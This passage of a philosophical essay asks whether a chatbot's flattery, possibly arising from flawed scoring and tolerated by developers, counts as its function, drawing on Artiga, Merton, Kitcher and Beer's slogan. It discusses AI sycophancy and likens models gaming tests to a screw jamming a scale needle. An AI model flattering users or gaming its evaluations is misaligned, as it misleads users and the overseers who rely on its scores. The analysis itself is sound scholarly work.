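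By this standard, flattery doesn't become a chatbot's function just because people enjoy it and use the chatbot for it. Someone has to develop the chatbot further for that use. The paper's examples of such development include training a model to be agreeable in tone. The paper does not consider a model that becomes more agreeable because of a flaw in the scoring, and the Play-Doh example doesn't cover that case because Play-Doh's makers knew what they were improving.

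### Artiga's two conditions

Artiga combines intentions and history in what he calls the dual-aspect theory. An effect F is a paradigm case of an artifact's function if and only if two conditions hold:

1. The artifact belongs to a type that people have reproduced partly because things of that type did F.
2. Someone with control over the artifact designs it, produces it or intends to use it for doing F.

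An effect that meets just one of these is still a function, but a marginal one, much as a penguin is a bird but not a typical bird. An effect that meets neither is not a function. Artiga's examples cover all the possibilities:

| Object and effect | Reproduced because of the effect? | Does anyone intend it? | Artiga's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hammer: drives nails | Yes | Yes | Paradigm function |
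| Amulet: protects from the evil eye | No | Yes | Marginal function |
| Totem pole: strengthens the group | Yes | No | Marginal function |
| Rock: blocks the wind | No | No | Not a function |

The marginal functions are less informative than the hammer's. You can infer almost nothing about an amulet's shape from knowing that it is for protection. The people who use totem poles may not know the poles' function, so it can be hard to distinguish from an accidental effect.

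A developer's tolerance of flattery satisfies neither condition. It does not show that anyone has reproduced chatbots because they flatter, and a developer can tolerate flattery without intending to use the model for it. Merely tolerated flattery is therefore at most a marginal function, like a totem pole's effect on the group, and only if people have reproduced chatbots partly because they flatter.

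Artiga's first condition is easier to meet than those of some selection theories, because it does not require competition. He thinks an umbrella would have the same function if it were the only model on the market. But the condition does require reproduction, and he denies that a one-off effect that nobody intended can be a function. On his account, therefore, flattery was not a function of the first chatbot that flattered people by accident.

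Flattery is very common among chatbots, but that doesn't show that companies have been reproducing it. Laptops have hummed for decades without anyone copying them for the hum. Similarly, if companies reuse a training method because it produces useful answers, each new model may flatter people as a side effect of that method. Flattery would be a paradigm function only if a company aimed at it and also based its later chatbots on earlier ones partly because their flattery had worked.

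### Unintended but recognised

The totem pole example comes from a discussion of what the sociologist Robert Merton called *latent functions*, which are consequences that help a system adapt or adjust but that nobody involved intends or recognises. *Manifest functions* also help the system, but the people involved intend and recognise them. Merton's best-known example of a latent function was the Hopi rain ceremony, which gathers scattered members of the group even though it does not produce rain.

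Suppose a company releases a chatbot without realising that it flatters people, and the flattery attracts subscribers. By Merton's definitions, attracting subscribers this way is a latent function. Complaints then alert the staff. The effect is no longer latent, because they recognise it, but it is not manifest either, because they still don't intend it. Neither of Merton's classes covers an effect that people know about and tolerate but don't intend.

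In *The Structure of Society* (1952), Marion Levy added two classes to Merton's manifest and latent functions, one for consequences that are unintended but recognised and one for those that are intended but unrecognised. Colin Campbell argued in 1982 that Merton had used the distinction between manifest and latent functions in several senses.

Levy's extra class gives tolerated effects a name, but that doesn't show that tolerance makes them functions. If flattery helped the company before the staff knew about it, it still helps now that they know, and their knowledge neither created nor removed the benefit. Likewise, a totem pole would still unite a village after an anthropologist published a book about it.

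Merton's definition also requires us to say which system benefits. He called consequences that make a system less able to adapt *dysfunctions*. A chatbot's flattery may be functional for the company because it keeps subscribers, and dysfunctional for families whose quarrels it prolongs. An effect can also benefit the company without being what the chatbot is for, just as a newspaper's sales can rise during a war even though selling newspapers isn't what the war is for.

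### The screw in the machine

Philip Kitcher proposed a single account of function for organisms and artifacts, in which "the function of X is what X is designed to do" (quoted by Bamford). For organisms, he puts natural selection in the designer's place.

In a 1993 essay, Kitcher imagines someone building a machine without realising that two of its parts need to be connected. By luck, a screw falls into the gap and lodges there, and the machine works. Kitcher holds that the screw's function is to connect the parts, although the builder had no intentions about the screw. It has this function because it helps the machine do the job she intended for the machine.

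This may be the best way to argue that flattery can be a function even if no one aims at it. Suppose a company wants its chatbot to please users, by whatever means, and doesn't know that it does so partly by flattering them. The flattery contributes to the company's overall aim, as the screw contributes to the builder's, so it would have a function before anyone at the company knew about it.

Suppose the builder opens the machine a year later, finds the screw making a connection she had left out, and leaves it there. The screw was already connecting the parts, so her tolerance gives it no new function. If it also rattles and she puts up with the noise, the rattling is still a side effect, because the machine would work just as well without the noise.

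Whether flattery resembles the screw depends on what the company is trying to achieve. If the machine were a kitchen scale and the screw jammed its needle at the weight an inspector expects, the scale would pass inspection, but the screw would not help it weigh anything. Flattery is like this screw if the company wants to give accurate advice and uses approval only to measure its success. Praise for a bad business idea may please the person who had it, but it does not help them decide whether to go ahead. Programs that contain the test answers are also like the jammed needle.

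Kitcher's account still depends on an intention, since the screw can contribute only to something the machine is already meant to do. On his account, flattery is a function only if the company aimed to please people and not to help them. An intentionalist would ask much the same question about the company's plans.

### "The purpose of a system is what it does"

The slogan comes from Stafford Beer, who applied cybernetics, the study of control and communication, to management. *Anthony Stafford Beer*, a collection of his sayings, traces it to *Diagnosing the System for Organizations* (1985). There he adds that there is no point in claiming that a system's purpose is "to do what it constantly fails to do." Quality Digest quotes him as saying that a good observer will "impute the purpose of the system from its actions."

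This is reasonable advice for a consultant whose clients keep repeating what their organisation is supposed to achieve. For AI, it would direct attention to what a chatbot does in conversation rather than to the company's statements about it. But it is a way of investigating purposes, and an observer who follows it can attribute the wrong purpose.

Scott Alexander criticised the slogan on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in 2025. He argues that if a cancer hospital cures two-thirds of its patients, its purpose is still to cure as many as it can, not two-thirds of them, and it falls short because cancer is hard to cure. When some readers defended the slogan, he replied in a second post that a purpose should help us predict what people will do. If the hospital were on course to cure 70% next year, nobody there would welcome a plan to bring the figure back down to 66%.

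The same test works for chatbots. If flattery is a chatbot's purpose, we should expect its developers to resist changes that reduce it. We can't find out whether they would by measuring how often the chatbot flatters people.

One reader defended the slogan with a version of the argument from acceptance. On this view, people who keep a system going once they know its results have tacitly accepted those results as its real purpose. The reader illustrated this with a joke about a man who gets a new cat from the shelter each time coyotes eat his last one, and whose neighbour remarks that he seems to be feeding shelter cats to coyotes.

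The neighbour's joke is a fair criticism of the man, who ought to keep his cats indoors, but it is wrong about why he gets them. He presumably wants a living cat, and he would be delighted if the coyotes moved away. Someone trying to feed coyotes would then have to find others.

Another reader counted accepted side effects as part of a system's purpose. In reply, Alexander imagines a government department that exists to emit carbon dioxide. People sometimes ride motorcycles along its network of pipes, so the department provides some transport, just as New York's buses emit some carbon dioxide. If every accepted effect were equally part of a system's purpose, we could no longer say that the buses are for transport and the pipes are for emissions.

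Leah Libresco Sargeant suggested a test based on the doctrine of double effect, which asks whether the system would happily switch to doing the good without the bad. Alexander finds this interesting but doubts that the question always has an answer for an organisation. A charity's staff and donors might gladly help the poor just as much without paying its chief executive a high salary, but the chief executive would object. An AI company could be similarly divided, with one team wanting to remove the flattery and another wanting to keep the return visits it brings.

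Wright could decide whether the high salary is part of the charity's purpose without settling whose wishes count. He would ask whether the salary helps explain why the charity still exists, perhaps by attracting a chief executive who is good at raising money. This suggests a narrower version of Beer's slogan, in which a system's purpose includes only the effects that help keep it going. New York would still run its buses if they emitted nothing, so their emissions would not count. A chatbot's flattery would count if the chatbot would have lost its users, and its place on the market, without it. Whether the company had noticed the flattery, or knowingly tolerated it for years, would not settle that question.
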